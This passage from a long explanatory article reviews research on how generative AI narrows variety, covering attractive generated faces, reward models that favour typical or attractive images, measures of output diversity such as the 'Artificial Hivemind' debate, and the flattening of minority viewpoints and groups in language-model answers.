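Attractive generated faces could also affect people who never use a generator. In a further experiment by Alvero and colleagues, 570 American adults assessed applicants for a customer-service job. Every participant rated the same 12 applicants, shown with photographs of real people. Eight others were mixed in with these, shown with ordinary photographs, retouched versions of those photographs, or AI-generated faces chosen for high attractiveness, depending on the condition. The written qualifications were the same in all three conditions.

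Participants who saw the generated faces recommended the 12 real applicants for an interview 72.5% of the time, compared with 77.4% for participants who saw only ordinary photographs. They also rated the applicants about 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness on seven-point scales. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

The generated faces may have had this effect because of their attractiveness rather than their artificial origin. Previous raters had given them an average of 5.75 for attractiveness and the ordinary photographs 2.99, whereas the retouching slightly smoothed and brightened the skin. The experiment did not include photographs of equally attractive real people, which might have had the same effect. The generated faces were also much more attractive than most generators' typical output. The likely harm is a contrast effect, which depends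 on how attractive the faces are and could occur even if they were highly varied and every user got the picture they wanted.

### Personal ideals that average ratings hide

All these ratings are averages over many people, and averages can make tastes look more uniform than they are. Suppose that each person i has an ideal face pᵢ and likes a face x less the farther it lies from that ideal, in proportion to the squared distance. If p̄ is the average of everyone's ideals, then

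average of |x − pᵢ|² = |x − p̄|² + average of |pᵢ − p̄|²

The last term measures how much people disagree, but it is the same for every face. So p̄ always has the best average rating, whether everyone shares that ideal or nobody does. A generator built to maximize average ratings would give everyone p̄.

In *Subjectivity and complexity of facial attractiveness*, Ibáñez-Berganza, Amico and Loreto (2019) looked for individual ideals by letting 95 people shape a face to their liking. Each person began with 28 random variations of one portrait, which differed only in proportions such as the width of the mouth or the length of the nose. The participant picked the face they preferred from each pair shown, and the program generated a new set from the chosen faces. After ten rounds, the faces in each person's set had become similar in their proportions.

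Six people each went through the procedure six times. Two faces shaped by the same person were more alike than two shaped by different people 79% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if everyone shared one ideal. The differences are small, around 3 millimeters per feature on a life-sized face. Ibáñez-Berganza and colleagues argue that ratings of natural faces don't reveal these differences because natural faces vary in so many ways at once. Almost everyone likes faces with no extreme features, which looks like agreement about beauty.

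These personal regions also contain information about the people who chose them. In *Unsupervised inference approach to facial attractiveness* (2019), Ibáñez-Berganza, Amico and colleagues predicted with at least 95% accuracy whether a man or a woman had shaped a given face. This figure may be too high if faces by the same person appeared in both the training and the test data, since the program could then have learned to recognize individuals. Gender would also be a poor substitute for asking people what they like, because the largest differences in the original experiment did not follow gender.

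The participants came from one cultural group and could not change a face's skin, hair or expression, so the experiment probably understates how much tastes differ. It did not involve a generative model, but it shows that a test of one would need to establish each person's own ideal and measure how close the model comes to it when that person asks for it.

### Automated judges that favor typical images

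Developers often use automated metrics to rank image models, filter training data and tune models. Some of these metrics are reward models trained on human preferences, while others, such as CLIPScore, measure how well an image matches a text without training on preferences. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tested whether such metrics score typical images higher than correct ones.

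Each test pairs a prompt with two images. In one test, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch. The other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but doesn't show the branch as described. A metric passes if it scores the correct image higher. The tests cover animals, objects and social stereotypes, such as the nationality of a rich person, but not facial beauty.

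People picked the correct image in 82% to 91% of pairs, depending on the category, while CLIPScore picked it in only 25% to 32%. Among the reward models, PickScore was correct in 31% to 34% of pairs, HPSv2 in 25% to 38%, and ImageReward in 48% to 62%. Random guessing would give 50%, so most of these metrics usually scored the typical image higher. The two kinds of image were about equal in technical quality, so quality cannot explain the result. GPT-5, acting as a judge, scored 51% to 56%, but this may understate its ability because it rated each image on a four-point scale and Roy and colleagues counted ties as failures.

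A metric can favor typical images even without training on preference data, as CLIPScore's results show. Training on preference data can also make it favor polished images. In *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared professional photographs that had deliberate blur or grain with clean generated images. The reward model HPSv3 gave the clean images higher scores even when the prompt asked for blur or grain.

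### Preference tuning as a possible cause

The most direct evidence on preference tuning comes from *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* by Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026). They first asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces, telling them that all were AI-generated when half were photographs. When comparing two photographs, participants tended to give the higher rank to the person they found more attractive. They did this even when asked to judge image quality, though less than when asked for their aesthetic preference.

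Reward models trained on such comparisons show the same bias. Mannering and colleagues edited 40 facial attributes, such as hair color and nose shape, one at a time. In four of five reward models, attractiveness correlated with the score more strongly than any other attribute did. The exception was ImageReward, whose developers had asked raters to consider fidelity and how well the image matched the text, with little emphasis on taste.

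Mannering and colleagues then tuned two older image models, one using HPSv2.1 and the other using PickScore. Over three rounds of training, the faces became more attractive, younger and more often female. This shows that preference tuning can cause the shift. But the researchers used an automated measure of attractiveness and did not test any current commercial system.

They also used a reward model to adjust the random starting noise of individual images, without changing the image model. Given the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", PixArt-α at first generated faces that matched the request, with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 20 steps of adjusting the noise to increase the reward, the average was 0.87. This result has little to do with variety and instead supports the second complaint about generative models, that common preferences override unusual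 requests.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique and found that reward models can also change a person's apparent race. The starting images showed non-White people, and the prompts mentioned only an occupation. Adjusting the images to raise their HPS score turned 89% of the people White, as judged by a classifier. The figure was 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP, the network behind CLIPScore. When the images were adjusted to lower the score, the people mostly stayed non-White, which suggests that the images weren't simply drifting back to what the generator usually produces.

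The reward models HPS and ImageReward gave Asian faces the lowest scores, but in Alvero and colleagues' audit of generators, Korean faces ranked near the top and faces from the three Black and African prompts ranked at the bottom. This difference is a reason to doubt that reward models explain the racial ranking in the audit.

Generated faces can also be unusually attractive without preference tuning. Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in 2022, before PickScore, ImageReward or HPSv2 existed, yet its faces scored between 1.05 and 1.57 standard deviations above photographs on the three automated measures. Its training images or sampling settings could be responsible. People put flattering pictures online, and developers often filter training data with automated aesthetic scores, so even an untuned model may have learned from faces selected for their looks.

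## Measuring how alike a model's texts are

To test a model's texts for lost variety, researchers choose prompts with many good answers, collect several answers to each, calculate how alike the answers are, and compare the result with a baseline.

The choice of prompts matters because repetition is often desirable. For example, a model should give the same answer each time it is asked the same arithmetic question. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on when variety is useful, lists creative writing, brainstorming and open-ended questions as tasks that call for varied answers.

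Each answer should come from a new conversation, so that the model can't see its earlier ones. A low temperature causes repetition, but a very high one produces gibberish, which scores as varied on most measures. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, had a chat model write book reviews and kept only those that passed an automatic check for coherent text. Nearly all passed at a temperature of 1, but only 51% did at 1.5.

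A similarity score means little without a baseline, because people also repeat one another when they answer some prompts, such as a request for newborn gift ideas. The best baseline is a set of answers that different people gave to the same prompt. A weaker alternative is a set of model answers that express different ideas, which shows how similar two answers can look when they share only the prompt.

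### Four measures of variety

The most common measure is *mean pairwise embedding similarity*. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts are unrelated. The measure is the average of this similarity over all pairs of texts.

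The *effective number* starts from groups instead. A person or a language model sorts the answers by idea, and the researcher calculates

effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of answers that express idea i. This is the exponential of the Shannon entropy, and it equals the number of equally common answers that would give the same entropy. Suppose a model gives four different answers with shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. The common answer contributes 0.85 × 0.163 = 0.138 to the entropy, and each rare one contributes 0.05 × 2.996 = 0.150. The total is 0.588, and exp(0.588) is about 1.8. Although this model has four answers, it is less varied than one that gives two answers equally often.

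The table compares the two measures, assuming a similarity of 0.85 between answers that share an idea and 0.70 between answers that don't. The mean similarity is then 0.70 + 0.15 × Σ pᵢ², because Σ pᵢ² is the chance that two randomly chosen answers share an idea.

| Shares of the ideas | Effective number | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| One idea, 100% | 1 | 0.85 |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 1.8 | 0.81 |
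| 50%, 50% | 2 | 0.78 |
| 25% each | 4 | 0.74 |
| 100 ideas, 1% each | 100 | 0.70 |

Going from one idea to a hundred lowers the mean similarity by only 0.15, so a small difference in mean similarity can reflect a large difference in the number of ideas.

The effective number also has weaknesses. It does not show how the answers are distributed, since two answers with shares of 73% and 27% also give about 1.8. It does not measure how different the ideas are from one another. It also depends on how finely someone sorts the answers. If the 85% are metaphors about rivers, and someone divides them equally into calm and rushing rivers, the effective number rises from 1.8 to 3.2.

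Small samples cause a further problem, because they leave out rare answers and so make a varied model look less varied than it is. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, correct for this by estimating each sample's *coverage*, the probability that the next answer would belong to a group already in the sample. With n answers, f₁ groups that contain one answer and f₂ groups that contain two, the estimate is

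coverage = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

If 100 answers include ten groups with one answer each and five groups with two each, coverage is about 90%. Wright and colleagues then discard answers from the better-covered samples until all samples have equal coverage.

The *Vendi score* combines embeddings with an effective number and doesn't require sorting the answers into groups. The researcher makes a table of the similarities between all K answers, divides it by K, and finds its eigenvalues, which describe how much the answers spread in each independent direction. The score is the exponential of the entropy of these eigenvalues. It is 1 for identical answers and K for completely unrelated ones. But answers to the same prompt are rarely unrelated, so the score can greatly understate the number of ideas. For example, 16 answers that express 16 different ideas would score only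 3.9 if every pair had a similarity of 0.70.

A fourth measure, *logical contradiction*, uses a classifier to judge whether one answer implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. This can reveal opposing opinions that an embedding model treats as similar because they concern the same topic. But it is of little use for metaphors or stories, which can differ without contradicting one another, and it can't distinguish a range of opinions from confusion. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, encountered the last problem with a version of the language model Olmo 3. Post-training had reduced the variety of its answers to prompts about contested values by 78% on the embedding measure, yet contradictions between the answers still outweighed agreements. They could not tell whether the model was expressing several viewpoints or was inconsistent.

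Counting different words can't replace measuring meaning, because a model's texts can become more alike in meaning while their wording becomes more varied. On prompts for short stories, the same model's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 before post-training to 0.80 afterward, while the mean embedding distance between its stories (1 minus their similarity) fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

### Book reviews and computer programs

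In an early study, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran define "generative monoculture" as a model's output varying less, in some chosen attribute, than the human-written data the model probably learned from. The attribute might be the sentiment of a review or the algorithm in a computer program.

One study collected ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books and asked several models to write up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier labeled every review as positive or negative. The reviews written by people were all positive for only 2.8% of the books, compared with 82.1% for Llama-2-chat and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Asking Llama-2-chat to write as various named people reduced its figure to 58.1%.

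These results show that variety was lost, but not which prototype the models were moving toward. For example, if most readers liked a book, a positive review is both the most common kind and probably the kind users find most agreeable, so a shift toward positive reviews could be a move toward either.

The study also found a case in which less variety may be acceptable. For 100 easy problems from programming contests, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet produced programs that resembled one another much more than people's programs did and used a narrower range of algorithms. This comparison included only correct programs, so the greater variety in people's programs did not come from mistakes. The models' programs were also faster on average and more than twice as likely to be correct. This helps a programmer who wants one working solution, but widespread use of similar programs could spread the same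 security flaw to many companies.

### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known evidence of similarity between models comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (University of Washington's Allen School, 2026). Jiang and colleagues collected 26,070 open-ended queries that real users had sent chatbots. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers to each query from each model.

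In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a query was above 0.8. Answers to different queries typically had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Different models' answers were also similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models could be told apart by their answers. For each query, they pooled 50 answers from each of 25 models and found the 50 most similar answers. If every model's answers were distinctive, all 50 would come from a single model, but on average they came from about eight.

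The paper's most prominent example was a request for a metaphor involving time. Jiang and colleagues wrote that the answers of 25 models formed "just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

### A re-evaluation of the evidence

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute both this description and the choice of baseline in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 50 times each, and had a language model identify what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These figures add up to more than 100% because some answers contained several metaphors. The answers had one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rarer ones, such as a glacier, a candle and a tide, rather than two clusters.

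They found the same pattern in data from 43 of the original models, which Jiang and colleagues shared with them. A river appeared in 90.2% of those answers and weaving in 3.3%.

This correction makes the answers look more concentrated. Among the 617 new answers that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and the effective number was 1.86, almost the same as in the example with shares of 85%, 5%, 5% and 5%. Counting every metaphor in every answer gives an effective number of 6.2, but much of the difference comes from five models that often answered with a list of options. Of the 37 metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues found, 26 never appeared alone in an answer. They don't deny that the answers are concentrated, but they argue that the rare metaphors matter because a better prompt might bring out answers that a model already gives occasionally.

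The topic of time also favored the original claim. Schaeffer and colleagues tested twelve topics, including love, travel and food, and the answers about time were among the least varied.

Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline is more important, because it applies to all the queries. The baseline uses answers to different queries, which share neither a topic nor a format, so almost any two answers to the same query will look similar in comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same query that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. When they had a language model label the ideas, these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70, and about 20% exceeded 0.8. When they grouped the embeddings instead, the median was 0.72, and 32% exceeded 0.8. A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't prove that two answers express the same idea.

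Some of the effect survives this stricter comparison. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of answer pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different-idea pairs, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the difference is real. It implies considerable repetition of ideas. If 20% of different-idea pairs exceed 0.8, then even if every same-idea pair does too, the share of pairs with the same idea must be at least

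(0.612 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 52%

to produce the overall rate. With 32% instead of 20%, the minimum is 43%. Two equally common ideas would make 50% of pairs match, so these figures suggest that a typical query had an effective variety of only about two ideas. The estimate is rough because it assumes that different-idea pairs are equally similar in both sets of data.

The finding that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models is harder to interpret. If the models were interchangeable, those answers would come from about 22 of the 25 models, as in a random draw. If each model's answers resembled only its own, they would come from one. Eight is closer to one than to 22, so the models had much in common but were far from interchangeable. Nobody knows what the number would be for 25 people.

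The study has no human baseline, which affects all of its results. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a group of human writers might also favor that metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but discarded them because they suspected that most came from AI.

After the sampling method failed to restore variety, Jiang and colleagues concluded that more general solutions required changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this claim and showed that prompts could raise variety on embedding measures, for example by asking the model to act as a poet who avoids clichés. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, so the prompts clearly changed the texts but may not have produced more ideas.

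Jiang and colleagues published a revised version of their paper in October 2026. In it, they describe a main cluster of river metaphors and a secondary cluster of weaver metaphors, and make more cautious claims about the baseline and the remedy. They still report strong similarity within and between models, but acknowledge that embeddings may not capture the full variety of creative writing and that their study does not establish why the models' answers are alike.

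### Comparisons with human writing

Other studies compare models' texts with people's, and most find that people's vary more, as *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* did on average. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after accounting for differences in the answers' structure.

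*Expressing Social Emotions* (2026) compares how models and people rate emotions on a six-point scale. Different models' ratings were more like one another than like people's, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.47 respectively. These correlations don't measure how much people differed among themselves, so the paper also compares the spread of ratings using the effective number of points on the scale.

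In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison, using 1,039 short essays that people had written for 195 debates in the *New York Times*. They asked five models to write essays on the same questions. A language model then extracted each essay's main argument and judged which arguments substantially overlapped. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human arguments had no match among the other human essays, while only 3.4% of the model arguments had no match among the other model essays. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene while giving up excessive cleaning, but only two of the nine human writers did.

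The gap partly reflects how Kim and colleagues chose the arguments. They had each model write several essays per debate but used only one representative argument from each model. If all five models gave the same argument 40% of the time and various others the rest of the time, their representative arguments could all be identical even though most of their essays argued something else. The 3.4% is therefore good evidence that different models favor the same argument, but weak evidence about how much each model varies. The human baseline may also be unusually varied, since the newspaper invited the writers and an editor would have little reason to publish the same argument five times.

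Still, the result holds in a second publication, and for supporting points as well as main arguments. In longer essays from the *Boston Review*, 78.6% of human arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% of the models'. When essays in the *New York Times* debates shared a main argument, 41.0% of people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

Kim and colleagues then asked each model for a varied set of essays. The share of unique arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, which was higher than the human figure. But even Gemini produced only 55% of the distinct arguments that people had made, and many of its arguments had no counterpart in the human essays. A model's essays can thus be as varied as people's and still miss many of the arguments people make.

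Recovering half of the human arguments may nevertheless be a good result, because a second group of human writers would not reproduce them all either. If 65.3% of arguments have no match among about four other writers, a new group of five would match only about 40% of the first group's arguments, assuming that both groups came from the same population and that every argument was equally likely to be matched. By this rough estimate, the models did at least as well as another group of people would have.

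Together, however, the five models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that just one person had made. Some difference is inevitable, because an argument that several people made is easier to match, but it means a high overall score can conceal the loss of unusual arguments.

Wright and colleagues used a different baseline, the web pages a person would find with a search engine. They asked 27 models about 155 topics with 200 differently worded prompts, such as requests for an essay. They broke the 1.7 million answers into 70 million individual claims and grouped the claims with the same meaning. GPT-5's claims were the most varied, with an average effective number of 2,621 per topic. The first 40 Google results for each topic had 3,110, or 18.7% more. The true difference is probably larger, because many web samples had lower coverage than the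 models' samples.

This baseline is suitable for studying what happens when people replace web searches with questions to a chatbot, but not for comparing a model with an individual writer. The effective number also doesn't measure quality, since a false claim raises it as much as a true one.

Wright and colleagues also found that newer models generally made more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more of their training data. Giving the models search results increased variety substantially.

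The improvement over time seems to conflict with other findings, but the studies measured different things. Wright and colleagues measured the range of claims that each model made across 200 prompts. Patel and colleagues, cited in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), found that the embeddings of different models' answers moved closer together between 2023 and 2026. Schaeffer and colleagues found that their newer models were still repetitive on the original measure, with an average similarity of 0.805 among one model's answers to the same prompt. Each model could cover a wider range of claims while different models increasingly covered the same range. People who rely on one model would then see more variety than before, but they would gain less by asking a second model.

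## Testing whether minority viewpoints and groups are flattened

Critics often say that language models "flatten" minorities, a word that covers at least three failures. A viewpoint may be missing from a model's default answers. When a user asks the model to speak for a group, it may portray the group as outsiders see it, or it may portray the group's members as more alike than they are. A model can have one of these faults without the others. For example, its accounts of a blind person's life could vary widely but all reflect sighted people's assumptions.

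### Viewpoints missing from default answers

The usual test starts with an opinion survey. Researchers put the survey's multiple-choice questions to a model, work out how often it chooses each option, and compare the result with people's answers. A common measure of the difference is the total variation (TV) distance,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where P(x) is the model's share of answers for option x and Q(x) is the public's. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 when the two have no answers in common. If 55% of people approve of a president and a model approves 99% of the time, the distance is ½ × (0.44 + 0.44) = 0.44.

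*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) made this approach well known, using 1,498 questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. One of OpenAI's tuned models, text-davinci-003, gave answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to other countries and found similar mismatches.

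Newer models can be just as lopsided. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol eight two-sided questions from two Korean surveys. On six of them, it took the same side at least 99% of the time, although no more than 70% of the Korean public held either position. On two of those six, it chose the position that fewer Koreans held, so it was not simply repeating the majority view. They ran the model at temperature 0, so the test exaggerates how one-sided it would be in ordinary use.

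A survey also forces the model to pick one option, so it can't detect when a chatbot would describe several views in one reply. According to *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, such combined replies explain much of the apparent loss of variety in tuned models' answers to open-ended questions. These answers leave out unhelpful material and are longer, so one answer combines points that a base model would spread over several.

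In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models' written answers instead. The name refers to the Overton window, the range of opinions that count as reasonable in public debate. They recruited 1,208 Americans, who each answered three of 60 questions about politics and values. Participants wrote their own view, voted on other participants' statements, and rated how well each of eight models' answers represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar opinions. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held that viewpoint rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

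The models covered 39% of viewpoints on average. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have scored 17%, which implies that a typical question had about six viewpoints and the models covered a little over two. The eight models' answers combined covered only 69%. Some of the missing views were common. When the researchers weighted each viewpoint by the number of people who held it, the average rose only to 48%, and seven of the eight models scored lower than they would have by covering only the largest group's viewpoint on every question.

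Of these tests, this one comes closest to measuring a loss to real people, because the people concerned judged the answers themselves. It works less well for the rarest opinions. About 60 people answered each question, so the result for a view held by 5% of them depends on about three people. A view held by 1% of Americans would more likely than not have no supporter in the sample. The study also did not measure how many viewpoints a human-written answer would cover, so 100% may be an unrealistic standard.

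Yang, Wenger and So (2026) show how to set a fairer standard in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, though they study creative tasks rather than opinions. They collected two samples of human responses of equal size and counted how many responses in one had a close match in the other. About 89% did in each of three tasks, including Harry Potter fan fiction. Samples of the same size from five small open models, at a temperature of 1, matched only 50% to 55% of the human responses on average. The models fell furthest behind on the human responses that were least like the rest.

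A high coverage score can also be misleading, because a model could raise it by listing every position it can generate, including ones nobody holds, or by rewording the same position several times. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, therefore recommends checking that people support the views in an answer and that the views are distinct. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once a user has revealed a belief, so a test with neutral questions would overstate the range of viewpoints such a user sees.

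### Groups as outsiders see them

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models' portrayals of a group are closer to how its members describe themselves or to how outsiders imagine them. Their 3,200 American participants answered questions either as themselves or as they thought a member of another group would. Four models answered the same questions after being told to speak from the perspective of one of 16 groups. The researchers then compared the models' answers with both sets of human answers.

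Four models and six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each group. On the question of what it is like to belong to the group, the models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, this was true in more than half the comparisons for people with impaired vision, non-binary people, women and Generation Z, but in fewer than a third for White people. One GPT-4 answer attributed a visually impaired person's opinion of immigration to their being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border.

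Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is that training text rarely identifies its author's background. Text that does mention a group is often written by someone outside it. White people seldom mention that they are White, for instance, so the label often comes from others. If this is right, a name should work better than a label, because names often appear next to what their owners wrote. Replacing "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants, though a gap remained. Using names made less difference for White people.

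The instructions may explain part of the resemblance to outsiders. Both the models and the outsiders were told to write as someone else, which encourages mentioning that person's identity, whereas members spoke for themselves. The models date from 2023, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The study judged the models' answers against real people's words, but it did not measure whether members of these groups felt misrepresented by those answers.

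### Members who are too alike

In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) measured how similar GPT-3.5's texts about the same group were to one another. They had the model write 52,000 texts of about 30 words, such as stories and biographies, about men and women from four American racial and ethnic groups. Compared with texts about White Americans, texts about African Americans were more alike by 0.33 standard deviations, those about Asian Americans by 0.31, and those about Hispanic Americans by 0.18. Texts about women were more alike than those about men by only 0.037 standard deviations.

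These effects are modest. If the similarities follow bell curves, a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The figure for women compared with men is roughly 51%.

Earlier work had found that the difference between groups persists even at higher temperatures. *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (Lee and Jeon, 2025) examined why. Six newer models wrote stories about Black and White men and women. Stories about Black people were more alike than those about White people in five of the six models, and stories about women were more alike than those about men, also in five.

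The study also measured how uncertain each model was about every next token. If more certain predictions made the stories about Black people more uniform, uncertainty should have been lower in those stories. But differences in uncertainty by race matched the differences in story similarity in only two models, and no model was significantly more certain when writing about women. A higher temperature makes word choice more random for every group, so there is no particular reason to expect it to close the gap.

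Both studies only compare model outputs about different groups, so they cannot show whether the texts about a group vary less than its members do. Wang and colleagues compared models' answers with people's own. For nearly every group and measure, all four models' answers varied less than those of the group's members. Raising GPT-4's temperature to 1.4 produced nonsense, and even then only the measure of unusual wording reached the human level.

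### Caricature and flattening

*When Synthetic Users Fail*, by Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), seems to contradict the idea of flattening. They gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents, asked how each person would answer, and measured how much of the variation in answers a trait such as political leaning explained:

η² = variance between groups / total variance

Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% for people and up to 67% for the models. Chen and colleagues conclude that models caricature groups rather than blur them together.

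η², the share of total variance that lies between groups, can rise because groups move apart or because their members become more alike. Suppose the variance is 1 between groups and 9 within them, so η² is 10%. If a model reproduces every group's average correctly but reduces the variance within groups to 0.5, η² rises to 1/1.5, or 67%, although the groups are no further apart.

Chen and colleagues also found that the gaps between groups were two to four times too wide. Uniformity within groups can cause this exaggeration, so the two can be the same fault. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy. If a model gives every person their group's majority answer, the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 100.

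The design of the test may have encouraged this exaggeration. As with the income predictions described earlier, the best single guess about each person leaves out the variation that the profile cannot explain. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the exaggeration remained when the models gave a probability for every answer, and the models weren't especially good at guessing. On the American survey, the best model was right 58.9% of the time, the same as a simple table of the most common answer among people with similar demographics. On an international survey of values, the table was right 38.8% of the time and no model exceeded 28%.

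These errors harm people when someone relies on the simulated answers. Chen and colleagues calculated that a company or agency using these answers to find the group with the strongest opinion would pick the wrong group at least half the time. This is an estimate, since they did not observe real decisions.

### Simulated populations

Varied answers do not prove that a model is simulating different people. Suppose half of a population always associates the word "obligation" with gray and the other half always associates it with red. A model that picks gray or red at random each time would produce the same overall shares, but it would resemble one undecided person rather than two groups who disagree. To distinguish random variation from stable disagreement, researchers need to question each simulated person more than once.

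Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025) describe such a test in *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models*. In an existing experiment, people had chosen from 88 colors the one they most associated with a word. They did this twice for each word, so the researchers could compare how much each person's answers varied with how much people differed from one another. The researchers simulated individuals in ten open models by changing the temperature or adding a different context to each prompt, such as a description of a person. A second task tested whether the simulated individuals had different concepts of animals and politicians, using questions about which of two things was more similar to a third.

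No model came close to human diversity on the color task, and only a few models without preference tuning did on the other task. Models tuned on human or AI preferences were generally at least as uniform as their counterparts without this tuning, except for the Gemma models when the temperature varied. Adding unrelated, randomly shuffled text to the prompts increased diversity more than describing a person did. The test concerns how people understand ordinary words, so it shows a limit of simulated research participants rather than a harm to any particular minority.

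Jang, Min and colleagues found the same lack of individual differences in a current model. They had GPT-6 Sol take on 640 invented Korean identities based on census data. Two identities with the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options on a survey question 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents matched in the same way.

The simulated differences between demographic groups were also often wrong. In 110 comparisons, the simulated Koreans matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and showed no difference ten times. Describing the simulated people in more detail did not reduce the average error in estimated support for a position, which was 30 percentage points with only age, sex, education and region, and 31 with a full life story.

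A simulation can match the overall results for every question and still produce combinations of answers that no one in the population gives. Suppose half of a population supports both of two policies and the other half opposes both. A model that answers each question at random would match the 50% support for each policy, but half of its simulated people would support one policy and oppose the other. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) therefore recommends checking the correlations between answers as well as the share of people who give each answer.

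### Describing opinions without reproducing them

As the *CogGym* comparison with psychology experiments suggested, a model may give uniform answers even when it can report that people disagree. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested whether models that can describe a distribution can also sample from it. They told GPT-4o to give a number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely, and repeated the request 200 times. It gave the same number 94.3% of the time instead of about 20%. When they asked for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it always answered A. When they swapped the percentages, it always answered B, so it was using the percentages to pick the more likely answer rather than to vary its answers.

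Raising the temperature could not correct this. GPT-4o favored A by odds of about 2.5 million to one, whose natural logarithm is 14.75. A temperature of T divides this logarithm by T. Odds of 70 to 30 have a logarithm of 0.85, so reaching them would require a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI allows at most 2.

The severity of this failure varies among newer models. Given the same instruction to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, GPT-5.4 gave its most frequent number 46% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 61% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 100%.

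GPT-4o came very close to the target when the researchers asked it to state the probabilities or to list 20 answers in one reply. This is a weak test of knowledge because the prompt had already given the target. Their test with 100 Pew questions is more informative. GPT-4o answered each question as 100 different people, described by six facts such as age, race and party. The combined answers had an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey. The distance fell to 0.22 when the researchers instead used a single request to estimate the public's answers.

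In a smaller test, GPT-4o answered the same question 50 times as the same person, described by six facts, and in 57% of cases it gave the same answer every time. A real person would also be fairly consistent, but the six facts fit many people who disagree, and the model wrongly gives all of them the same opinion.

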